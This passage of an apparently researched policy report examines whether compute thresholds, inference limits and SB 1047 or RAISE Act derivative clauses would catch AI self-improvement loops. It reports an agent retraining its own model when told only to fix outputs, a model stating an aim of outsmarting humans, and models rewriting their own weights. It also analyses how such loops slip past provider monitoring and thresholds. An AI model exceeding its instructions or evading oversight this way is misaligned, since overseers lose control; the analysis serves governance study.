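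In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters chose from a list of data transformations and training settings to train itself on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. After reinforcement learning on 11 puzzles, it made five attempts at each of eight others. Its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of the 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before the reinforcement learning. Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and the best human-designed settings still did better.

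When the researchers applied SEAL's self-edits for a series of passages one after another, the model's accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. This limits any process that repeatedly trains the same weights on new material, because the total improvement can be much smaller than the sum of the separate improvements. A developer can reduce this forgetting by training on old material again, which takes more compute.

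*Absolute Zero* (2025) does not use supplied passages. Its model invents small programming puzzles and then tries to solve them. In each puzzle, it must work out a program's output, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fits a set of examples. A Python interpreter checks that each program runs safely and gives the same result every time, and grades the answers. The model gets the highest reward for inventing puzzles that it solves only occasionally, which keeps the difficulty near the limit of its ability.

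Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on an average of mathematics and programming benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained just 3.2 points and sometimes produced disturbing reasoning, including a stated aim of outsmarting humans. Because the system practised only on code, its gains in mathematics make *Absolute Zero* the best evidence among these systems that self-directed training can improve skills beyond the one practised. The method still depends on a grader that is always right, and an interpreter can serve as one for code but not for most other work.

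People also still design the learning procedure in these loops. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL that uses the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself. This could include collecting data, rewriting the scaffold or changing how the model runs. But both studies let the model choose only the training data and settings, because arbitrary self-edits are hard to construct and evaluate.

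### The compute in one round

SEAL is expensive for its size, because it tests every self-edit by fine-tuning a model on it. Each round covered 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage and three trials per self-edit, or 750 small fine-tuning runs. According to Zweiger and colleagues, that took about six hours on two H100 chips. At their rated speed, the chips could have done at most:

2 chips × 21,600 seconds × 10^15 = 4.3×10^19 FLOP

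This is almost the same as the 4.2×10^19 FLOP for one fine-tuning round in the 70B example, although SEAL's model is only about a tenth as large. The 47.0% result took two rounds, which used at most 8.6×10^19 FLOP, or about $60 at the price used earlier. Alibaba used about 8.2×10^23 FLOP to train the original 7.6-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, so SEAL added at most about 0.01%.

Nearly all of that compute goes to trials that the program then discards. The model a round produces has trained only on the 50 winning self-edits. If each is 500 tokens long, training on them once takes about 1.1×10^15 FLOP. That is almost 40,000 times less than the whole search takes, so a limit set specifically on modifications would need to specify whether it counts the whole search or only the update that is kept.

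The training method also affects the compute count. SEAL and SIA both use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The backward pass still runs through the whole model, but it doesn't compute a correction for each frozen weight. Training then takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, and a fine-tuning round of the 70B example falls to 2.8×10^19 FLOP. The 6 FLOP rule of thumb is therefore about 50% too high for many low-compute modifications.

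SIA's gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model, needs about a fourteenth as much compute per training token as the 70B model, whichever method the developer uses. Hexo Labs reports no chip hours or token counts, so there is no sound way to estimate the loop's total compute.

### Changing weights without training

In late 2026, researchers began to test a method that requires no training, in which an agent inspects a model, works out which weights cause a fault, and writes new values for them directly. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes a study by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra did this to a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, about 130,000 numbers, and the Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

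Much of that gain probably came from ability the model already had. The model's developer warns that it can get stuck in loops of repeated reasoning, and the edit repaired a cause of those loops. *Steering Out of the Loop* (2026), which examines whether such edits add reasoning ability, reproduces the agents' instructions, which explicitly permitted fixing repetition. A model that stops repeating itself can finish more answers without learning any mathematics. Willison also cites the software engineer Sean Goedecke's objection that Astra followed the same steps a human researcher would.

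*Reinforcement Building* tried direct edits on its security agents and found the same limit. The agent changed only 64,512 of one model's 32.7 billion weights. A comparable edit to a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, raised its score by 7 percentage points. Most of the smaller model's failed repairs left the security flaw in place, and a small edit was unlikely to teach it a correct repair. Direct editing seems better at removing a bad habit than at adding a skill.

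In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights and gained 6.6 points, and its score kept rising over eight sessions. Smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The successful model used only forward passes, as in ordinary inference, and writing the new values took almost no arithmetic. Under a rule that defines training as a particular procedure, this could therefore count as zero modification compute, even though the weights had changed permanently.

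### From single repairs to repeated rounds

Eight sessions of improvement is more than most of these studies attempted, but too few to show where the gains would stop. Irregular's agent made one repair to one skill. The modified model later powered other coding agents, but there was no reason for the repair to make it better at coding or at modifying models. SEAL's gains partly erase one another. None of these results shows a model whose general ability keeps growing as it retrains itself.

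Alibaba's work on its flagship model comes closer. *Qwen de Alibaba se entrenó solo 33 veces sin humanos* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the company announced Qwen3.8-Max had completed 33 rounds of training and post-training in a little over a month, without human intervention. Its score on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. That is an improvement in general ability, but the starting and final scores alone don't show whether the later rounds helped as much as the early ones.

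Loops on that scale can use a lot of compute. Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 5.7×10^11 FLOP, 36% more than for the 70B example. Alibaba's total depends on how many tokens it used, but about 3,900 H100 chips at their rated speed perform 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. A large company could therefore use a whole threshold's worth of compute on automated retraining in a month. That retraining would show up in a cumulative count, but an agent's one-dollar repair would not.

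## Counting inference compute

Training thresholds leave out inference, which makes up most of the computation in a self-improvement loop. Several researchers want regulators to count it too. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend this to the United States and the European Union. They argue that a developer can otherwise shift compute from training to inference and get an equally capable system that stays below the threshold.

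To apply the recommendation, regulators would need to know how much extra inference improves a system's abilities. They would also need a way to distinguish inference that makes a system more capable from inference that serves more customers.

### How extra inference buys ability

The simplest method is to let the model write more before it answers, so that it can build on partial results and correct mistakes. Inference compute rises roughly in proportion to the length of the reasoning.

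A model can also attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a reliable checker picks out any correct answer, the chance of success after k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. Software tests and proof checkers can identify a correct attempt. Without such a check, the system needs another way to choose, such as taking the most common answer.

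*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) shows why voting is much weaker than a perfect checker. Suppose a model answers one yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. With a perfect checker, ten attempts at each question almost guarantee a correct answer to both. With 101 votes, the model gets the easier question right about 98% of the time and the harder one only 2% of the time, because voting reinforces whichever answer the model gives more often. Even a perfect checker doesn't help with problems the model never solves, and the paper's formula includes a share of such problems.

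Tree search combines the two methods. The system explores several partial solutions, scores them, and spends more computation on the promising ones. The trained network in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search.

A developer can also run many agents in parallel. The formula for repeated attempts applies if the agents work separately, but not if they divide the work and read one another's results. In the second case, Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note, the benefit depends on the model's training as well as on the amount of inference.

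### What inference is worth in training compute

Researchers express the tradeoff between training and inference compute as an exchange rate, meaning the extra inference compute a model needs to match one trained with more compute. Estimates from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest because they largely predate models trained to reason at length. The best known is a 2023 Epoch AI analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, which found that cutting training compute by a factor of ten required 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

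Some of the later figures still rest on that work. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) is the first version of an essay by Toby Ord, who studies AI governance at the University of Oxford. It offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under this rule, ten times as much inference compute is equivalent to about five times as much training compute. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) gives a similar rate, also based on the earlier research.

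| Estimate | Increase in inference | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2023 analysis (historical) | 10 to 100 times | 10 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Ord | About 1,000 times | 100 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, measured in 2026 | 14 to 25 times | 10 times |

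The last row has a range because Ruiloba Portilla's figures don't quite agree. He compared models on a test of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14.

The rate in FLOP may be lower still, because a model with less training compute is often smaller and uses less compute per token. Under the usual recipe, a model with ten times the training compute has about three times as many parameters. The smaller model would then use only four or five times as much compute as the larger one to process 14 times as many tokens.

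Inference compute can replace training compute over a much wider range in mathematics and coding than in most other work, as one would expect where a program can check the answers, but the exchange rate is not noticeably better than for other tasks in the table. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, the useful range is often a few orders of magnitude, after which further inference brings diminishing returns. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, a December 2025 mathematical study of a simplified model, finds that extra inference beats extra training only when the grader is good and the task is easy enough.

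Ruiloba Portilla's data also show that the gain depends on the task and the model. He compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which had about a ninth of the training compute. On a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On a customer-service test, the smaller model gained more. Extra inference therefore seems to help small models least on the hard tasks where they most need it.

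Performance levelled off or fell past a certain number of tokens in every period he examined. But his data cover single runs with longer or shorter reasoning, and he notes that they leave out repeated sampling and filtering. A coding loop works mainly by repeatedly trying and testing code, so the plateaus he found are weak evidence that such a loop will soon stop improving.

Training and inference are also hard to separate in reasoning models. Ord's essay *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* (2025) examines a model whose score on hard mathematics problems rose by 34 percentage points after reinforcement learning. Six of those points came from better answers at the same length, and the other 28 came from reasoning up to 30 times as long, which the training had taught the model to use. A small amount of extra training compute can therefore make a large amount of inference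 worthwhile, but a training threshold counts only the training compute and not the inference.

Ord also estimates that increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold improves results about as much as increasing inference compute 100-fold. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this estimate relies heavily on a published OpenAI chart with no numbers on its compute axis, and that newer training methods may do much better. Both agree that using more inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks the model can already sometimes do.

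### Inference during deployment and during training

How inference affects a compute threshold depends on when it takes place. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference during deployment, when a finished model works on a user's task, from inference during training, when a developer uses a model's outputs to train another model or a new version of the same one.

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference during deployment to perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. It would match models well above the EU and California thresholds, but its official compute count would stay below both.

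Ruiloba Portilla considers this example overstated, though his own exchange rate nearly reproduces it. At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of training, matching an increase in training compute from 10^24 to 10^27 takes about 16,000 times as much inference. He mainly objects that a model stops benefiting from extra inference long before it has used that much. Ord accepts that current methods reach plateaus but expects developers to raise them, and points out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. Those are two different models, so the comparison doesn't show that either could make good use of a 10,000-fold increase.

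Ord also argues that heavy reliance on inference would make open-weight models somewhat less important, because the weights are free to download but would be expensive to run at scale. The exception is a user who needs excellent results on only a few tasks, such as a developer running a self-improvement loop. At the optimistic chip price used earlier, running the 70B example for 10 billion tokens costs about $1,000, and the developer pays this once for an improvement that may last.

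Inference during training has a different effect, because it usually counts towards the threshold. Ord's main concern is a cycle in which a developer uses extra inference to improve a model's answers, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the extra inference, and repeats the process. AlphaGo Zero worked this way. Its network played 25,000 games against itself using search, then trained to predict the moves the search had chosen. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol, and it kept improving for 40 days.

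Ord doesn't know whether the method would work on language models, and as of October 2025 he had seen no laboratory use it on them successfully. If it did work, he expects the total compute would pass the EU threshold. Secrecy would then be the harder problem, because the EU's duties apply when a developer puts a model on the market, and a company could improve a model internally for a long time before that.

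His expectation fits a large laboratory better than a small self-training loop. The 70B example is 3.7×10^24 FLOP short of the EU threshold. Even if the compute used to generate its own training data counted, the model would have to write about 26 trillion tokens to close the gap, which would take more than 2,600 rounds at 10 billion tokens per round.

Ord became less pessimistic about thresholds during 2025. In the February version of his essay, he described inference scaling as breaking the whole strategy, but in the October version he says that it complicates the strategy. He notes that the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training compute, since large models benefit from inference too. He considers adding a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models with post-training that lets them use a lot of inference. This would cover the 70B example once somebody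 had trained it to reason at length, but not the same model in a scaffold that makes many attempts and tests them, since that needs no post-training. Ord warns that the extra threshold would make the rules more complex and less clear.

### A score that combines training and inference

Adding inference directly to training compute barely changes the total, as the estimates for the scaffold loops showed. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues therefore suggest adding logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition and so match the way the exchange rate works:

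score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The paper calls the formula straightforward but imperfect. It doesn't give values for the weights a and b, or specify whether to count inference compute over one task, one user or the model's whole lifetime.

Forethought's rule of thumb supplies a possible set of weights, with a = 1 and b = 0.7. If an answer of 1,000 tokens is the baseline, the score for one task becomes:

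score = log10(training compute) + 0.7 × log10(tokens used / 1,000)

A score of 25 then corresponds to the EU threshold and 26 to California's. The table applies the formula to the 70B example.

| Task | Tokens | Score | Equivalent training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1,000 | 24.8 | 6.3×10^24 |
| Answer twice as long | 2,000 | 25.0 | 1.0×10^25 |
| Long reasoning | 100,000 | 26.2 | 1.6×10^26 |
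| 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens | 1 million | 26.9 | 7.9×10^26 |
| Self-improvement loop | 10 billion | 29.7 | 5.0×10^29 |

The loop does change the score, which is an advantage over a training threshold, but so does almost everything else. The 70B model crosses the EU threshold when its answer grows from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and California's at about 52,000 tokens. The figure for the loop is meaningless as a measure of ability, because nobody has evidence that the exchange continues over seven orders of magnitude. A more realistic formula would cap the credit for inference, and the right cap would vary with the task, the model and the quality of the checker.

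Using total inference instead of inference per task would make the score less useful. A popular service that generates a trillion tokens would score 1.4 points higher than a loop that generates 10 billion, as if the service's model had 25 times as much training compute. But the service may only be answering simple questions for millions of people.

A developer also cannot know, before releasing an open-weight model, how much inference others will use with it. Forethought argues that thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, whereas a threshold that includes inference would depend on how people use them. The same weights could be below the threshold on one computer and above it on another. A regulator could avoid this by assuming a standard inference budget for every model, but whether a model crossed the threshold would then again depend only on its training compute.

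### Why a total catches products before loops

A simpler rule would limit the total inference an operator runs. That total is easy to calculate, but it mostly measures how popular the operator's models are.

Suppose a company uses the 70B model to run a service that generates a trillion tokens a day:

2 × (7×10^10) × 10^12 = 1.4×10^23 FLOP per day

The service passes 10^25 FLOP in about 71 days, or 26 days if the regulator also counts the model's original training. A self-improvement loop that generates 10 billion tokens uses 1.4×10^21 FLOP, as much as the service uses in 14 minutes. The loop could run 7,000 times before its inference reached 10^25 FLOP.

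Lowering the limit to 10^21 FLOP would catch the loop, but the service would exceed that limit about ten minutes after opening. Any limit on the total low enough to catch the loop would first catch every sizeable service. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors would be even harder to catch, because their runs used only an estimated 0.24 billion to 9 billion tokens.

Commercial incentives make the problem worse. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* calculates how a developer should divide its compute between the two to reach a given level of performance at the lowest cost. If a tenfold increase in training compute can replace a tenfold increase in inference compute, and vice versa, the developer should use equal amounts of each. At Forethought's rate, about 59% should go to training. A successful product will therefore tend to use about as much compute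 for inference over its lifetime as it used for training. In the 70B example, inference compute equals training compute after 45 trillion tokens, or 45 days of the service.

Total inference compute could still be useful to a regulator worried about how many people a faulty system might affect, because it reflects the system's popularity. The EU's rules for large online platforms also take popularity into account. But measuring how widely a system is used is a different aim from detecting a model that has become more capable.

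### Limits per task and per user

A regulator could instead count inference separately for each task. The service's trillion tokens might consist of a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, while the loop uses 10 billion tokens on one goal. By this measure the loop is ten million times larger than a typical answer, which leaves plenty of room to set a limit between them.

The difficulty is defining a task, because a loop consists of many separate jobs and a scaffold can submit each one as a new request. In the estimates used earlier, one software-repair test takes about 1.09 million tokens, or 1.5×10^17 FLOP on the 70B model. An ordinary programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug might use just as much. A limit low enough to stop each step of the loop would also stop the bug fix, and a higher one would let the loop continue as separate requests.

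Any such limit would also become outdated quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. A token limit matched to this level of performance in April would have been almost nine times too high by December.

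A limit in FLOP would treat models unequally, since gpt-oss-120b can generate about 14 times as many tokens as the 70B model for the same compute. Developers also have a reason to favour models that need little compute to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who plans to make repeated attempts should train a smaller model on more data than the usual recipe recommends, so that each attempt takes less compute.

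Counting by user avoids having to define a task. If the service has 10 million users, they average 100,000 tokens a day each. Someone who runs the loop over a week uses 1.4 billion tokens a day, about 14,000 times the average, and would stand out among individual customers.

That person would not stand out among businesses. Anthropic's published limits allow customers on the highest standard tier up to 10 million input tokens a minute, or 14.4 billion a day. A company reading a large archive of documents could use more tokens in a day than the whole loop. Exceeding a per-user limit would therefore be better treated as a reason to ask questions than as proof that a customer is improving a model. Customers could also evade the limit by dividing the work between accounts or providers.

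Rate limits can at least slow a loop. On Anthropic's lowest paid tier, which allows 30,000 input tokens a minute, reading 10 billion tokens would take 231 days. On the highest standard tier, it would take 17 hours. Agents reread a lot of text, so input tokens probably make up most of a coding loop's total.

### What providers can already measure

Companies that sell access to models already collect much of the information these limits require. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, surveyed twenty ways to govern AI during inference and checked each against the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. He rated fifteen as deployable now, two as feasible within about two to three years, two as needing further research, and one as speculative. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty and gave five of them the same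 rating as Ansari.

The ratings of the mechanisms most relevant to loops are:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness against a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tokens for each request, including hidden reasoning | Deployable now | Relies on an honest provider |
| Linking requests to a verified account | Deployable now | Customers can use several accounts or providers |
| Limiting requests and tokens per minute | Deployable now | Large customers have high limits |
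| Running models in secure hardware that can prove which model ran | Two to three years | Major providers don't offer it through their model services |
| Mathematical proof that a given model produced an output | Five to ten years | Too slow and costly for large models |
| Measuring the energy used by each request | Speculative | No provider in the survey offers it |

"Deployable" means only that at least one major provider already sells the underlying technology. A regulator may still be unable to rely on it against someone trying to cheat, so Ansari also rated every mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, from a user with few resources to a government that runs its own models. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms work adequately against the weakest user. None works adequately against such a government, and only three offer partial protection.

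Most of the mechanisms depend on the host's cooperation. If the developer of a loop buys tokens from Anthropic or Google, the provider can count them, identify the customer and suspend the account. No provider can do this if the developer runs an open-weight model on its own server. Ansari argues that rate limits would have some effect even on people who run their own models, because they would still need a commercial platform to reach a large market, but a self-improvement loop doesn't need a market.

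Some developers will rent the server, so the cloud company could help count their compute. Ansari's earlier survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), found that cloud companies' billing records can already be used for monitoring because they show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. The survey describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without needing to see the customer's code or data.

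A warning based on chip-hours works much better for large training runs than for self-improvement loops. At an H100's rated speed, a warning at 10% of the EU threshold would come after about 280,000 chip-hours. Generating 10 billion tokens with the 70B model takes about 390 chip-hours, or two days on an eight-chip server. Even if the real figure were ten times higher, the loop would use less than 2% of the chip-hours needed to trigger the warning. A cloud provider's records also leave out whatever the customer runs on its own machines or rents elsewhere.

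Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic would likely miss a loop that edits only its scaffold, because the loop does no training and its computation resembles that of any other AI service. Such classifiers have reached 95% accuracy in cooperative tests, but nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. Meters built into the chips could count operations on private servers as well, but Ansari reports that tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Even a perfect meter would give the regulator only a total, with no indication of what the computation was for.

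### The privacy objection

A record that a customer used 10 billion tokens exposes little private information, but it doesn't show whether the computation was for a self-improvement loop or a translation business. To find out, somebody would have to read the prompts. These would usually make the purpose clear, but they may also contain medical questions, legal advice, trade secrets and private conversations.

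In *Beyond Training*, Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications rather than to financial reporting. He considers it unresolved whether privacy laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, would allow monitoring detailed enough to enforce a rule. The problem grows when a user in one country sends a request to a company in a second, which processes it in a third. Training a model raises fewer such concerns because it doesn't usually involve a continuous record of what individual users ask.

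A regulator could reduce the intrusion by collecting only token counts and account identities unless a customer passes a high limit. The customer would then have to explain the use, or the provider would examine a sample of requests under legal supervision. This would protect most users, but it would still miss small loops and those on private servers. Providers also don't keep the evidence indefinitely. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded from them.

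Secure hardware could partly resolve the conflict by confirming which model ran without revealing the prompt. A provider could attach a token count to that confirmation. Ansari notes that no legal framework yet exists for requiring such proof in a form that protects privacy.

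## Separate limits for derivative models in California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

Limits on inference depend on monitoring how people use a model, but legislators in California and New York drafted provisions based on where a model came from. Under these provisions, a model made from a regulated one could itself be regulated, even if making it took far less compute than the original training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill in September 2024, and New York removed the provision from its law in March 2026.

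### Covered models and their derivatives

The Californian bill, SB 1047, is formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Its main duties applied to developers of "covered models". A model could qualify in either of two ways:

- Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP, and that compute cost more than $100 million.
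- Somebody made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP, and that compute cost more than $10 million.

Developers would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. From 2027, a state agency could have revised the FLOP figures but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

At the optimistic chip price used earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, so a newly trained model would have needed about 1.4×10^26 FLOP to meet both conditions. For fine-tuning, the FLOP condition was stricter, since 3×10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million.

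A second category, covered model derivatives, consisted of copies that had not changed enough to become new covered models. It included unmodified copies, copies with post-training changes other than fine-tuning, some fine-tuned copies, and any "copy of a covered model that has been combined with other software". Because a scaffold is software, a covered model inside an agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine would have been a derivative from the first round, however the agent later changed its scaffold.

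SB 1047's derivative category probably included models whose weights were edited directly. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data. An agent that works out new weights and writes them in, as GPT-6 Astra did with a small Qwen model, is arguably not fine-tuning, but under the bill any other post-training change to a covered model also produced a derivative.

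Under SB 1047, a copy of a covered model fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP was a derivative only if the compute cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a covered model fine-tuned for $30 was therefore neither a covered model nor a derivative, although an untouched copy was a derivative. This looks like a drafting mistake. In the June 2024 version, summarised by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), every fine-tuned copy below the FLOP limit was a derivative. The legislature added the cost condition in August to protect people who fine-tune models, and a court might have read the text with that purpose in mind. Putting the $30 copy in a scaffold might also have made it a derivative again.

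### Who was responsible for a modified model

Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model past both limits became a developer, with the same duties as the company that trained the original. AGORA's archived copy of the final text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), sets out those duties. A developer had to write a safety protocol, assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and hire an outside auditor every year. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain attacks or crimes, or comparably grave harm.

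A person who modified a model had no duties if the modification stayed below the limits. The original developer still had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause or materially enable critical harm. If the model was open-weight, this duty also covered derivatives made by strangers. The duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled.

This arrangement made the base model's developer responsible for addressing the risks of self-improving agents before release. The safety protocol had to explain how the developer's tests dealt with post-training modifications. It also had to address the possibility that the model or a derivative could be used to make such modifications, or to create another covered model, in a way that might lead to critical harm. That possibility is close to a self-improvement loop. But an outsider who ran the loop on a published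 model would not have had to report anything, however much the agent improved.

A developer running its own self-improvement loop would have had to report some incidents within 72 hours, including a derivative acting "other than at the request of a user" in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Irregular's agent, which was told only to fix wrong outputs but retrained its own model, may have acted without a user's request, but it did not raise the risk of critical harm by teaching a model to write kelp queries.

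The Assembly committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee its model's safety through fine-tuning worth nearly a third of the original compute, as it would have had to. According to leaked figures that the committee warned might be unreliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI reported that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or 65 million times fewer than GPT-4's training used. If a few hundred thousand tokens can change how a model behaves, a limit of 3×10^25 FLOP is much too high to mark the point where a safe model might become unsafe.

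### How the fine-tuning limit changed

Before June 2024, SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned model as a derivative no matter how much compute the fine-tuning used. The California Legislature's draft of 5 June introduced a threshold of 25% of the compute used to train the original model. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who explains that if the fine-tuner used less than that, the original developer "did most of the work" and should bear the consequences. Later that month, the committee's amendments replaced the percentage with a fixed figure.

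| Version of SB 1047 | When the fine-tuner became responsible | Compute needed if the base took 10^26 FLOP | Compute needed if the base took 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5 June 2024 | Never | No limit | No limit |
| 5 June | Above 25% of the original compute | 2.5×10^25 | 2.5×10^26 |
| Late June | At 3×10^25 FLOP | 3×10^25 | 3×10^25 |
| Final text | At 3×10^25 FLOP, if it cost over $10 million | 3×10^25 | 3×10^25 |

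The percentage limit and the fixed limit are nearly equal for a base model trained with 10^26 FLOP. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the fixed limit is only 3% of the original compute, so responsibility passes to the fine-tuner much sooner than under the percentage limit. The European Union later chose a relative threshold of one third of the original compute.

Much of the opposition came from people who publish open-weight models or build on them. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 8 August 2024 that they supported its goals but had concerns about the text. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* argued that combining precaution with liability was incompatible with how programmers have developed and shared open-source software for decades. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* objected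 that an unelected board could change the fine-tuning limit arbitrarily and force even small teams to hire an auditor.

The August amendments largely answered the complaint about small teams. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have obligations, and that no agency could change that amount. The amendments also lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" and limited their responsibility to harm that their own model had caused or materially enabled.

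The more basic objection remained that SB 1047 would have kept a company partly responsible for what other people did with its published weights, even though the company could not control that use. The bill's supporters could reply that companies should therefore test a model thoroughly before publishing it, since nobody can recall it afterwards. Both points are sound, but judging by the committee's token figures, even thorough testing could not cover every modification within the limit.

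The amendments also made the limit apply to each person separately, because a published model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning. Four people could therefore each add 2.5×10^25 FLOP to the same model in turn, for a total of 10^26, without any of them becoming a developer. Calvin expected the common law to stop people from coordinating their runs to evade the rule. The common law would help much less where strangers build on one another's published work.

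### What the limit would have caught

The 70B example was not a covered model, since its training compute of 6.3×10^24 FLOP is about a sixteenth of the 10^26 threshold. The fine-tuning limit applied only to models made from covered models, so no amount of fine-tuning could have made the 70B model covered under that limit. Its scaffolds would not have been covered either, because only a covered model could have derivatives.

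Even for a covered model, the limit of 3×10^25 FLOP was far above the known compute of any modification described so far. Reaching it would take about 714,000 fine-tuning rounds of the size in the running example. SEAL's two rounds of self-training used at most 1/350,000 of the limit. Reaching the limit in 30 days would take about 11,600 H100 chips running at their rated speed, so the rule would have applied only to companies that could nearly afford to train a frontier model themselves.

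Newsom gave this gap as one of his reasons for the veto. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". His argument is a good one for a different rule, but the veto left smaller models as unregulated as before, and SB 53, which California adopted later, kept the 10^26 threshold.

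An earlier draft partly addressed the criticism. Until June 2024, the bill also covered any model trained with enough compute that it was likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, that clause would have covered models trained with less and less compute. The legislature replaced it with the $100 million condition.

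### Distillation in the RAISE Act

Distillation can give a small model some of the abilities of a much larger one without repeating the larger one's training. A developer has a "teacher" model answer many prompts and then trains a "student" model on the answers. If the developer can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, the student can also learn from those probabilities, which contain more information than the finished text.

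Training the 70B model on 10 billion tokens of a teacher model's output takes 4.2×10^21 FLOP, or about $3,000 of computing, and raises the 70B model's total by less than 0.1%. The teacher may have needed 10^26 FLOP to acquire the abilities it passes on, but none of that is included in the 70B model's total.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, set a separate limit for distilled models. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. The Senate's first draft, from March 2025, set no minimum cost for distilled models, so any model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one.

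The definition of distillation was narrow, covering only supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, trains a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A student that learned only its teacher's programming skills might not qualify. A model that trains on its own best answers, as in SEAL, would not qualify because it has no larger teacher. Reinforcement learning with a frontier model as the grader isn't supervised learning, so it also fell outside the definition. A model covered only because it was distilled couldn't pass that status on to its own student, because the teacher had to qualify through its own training compute.

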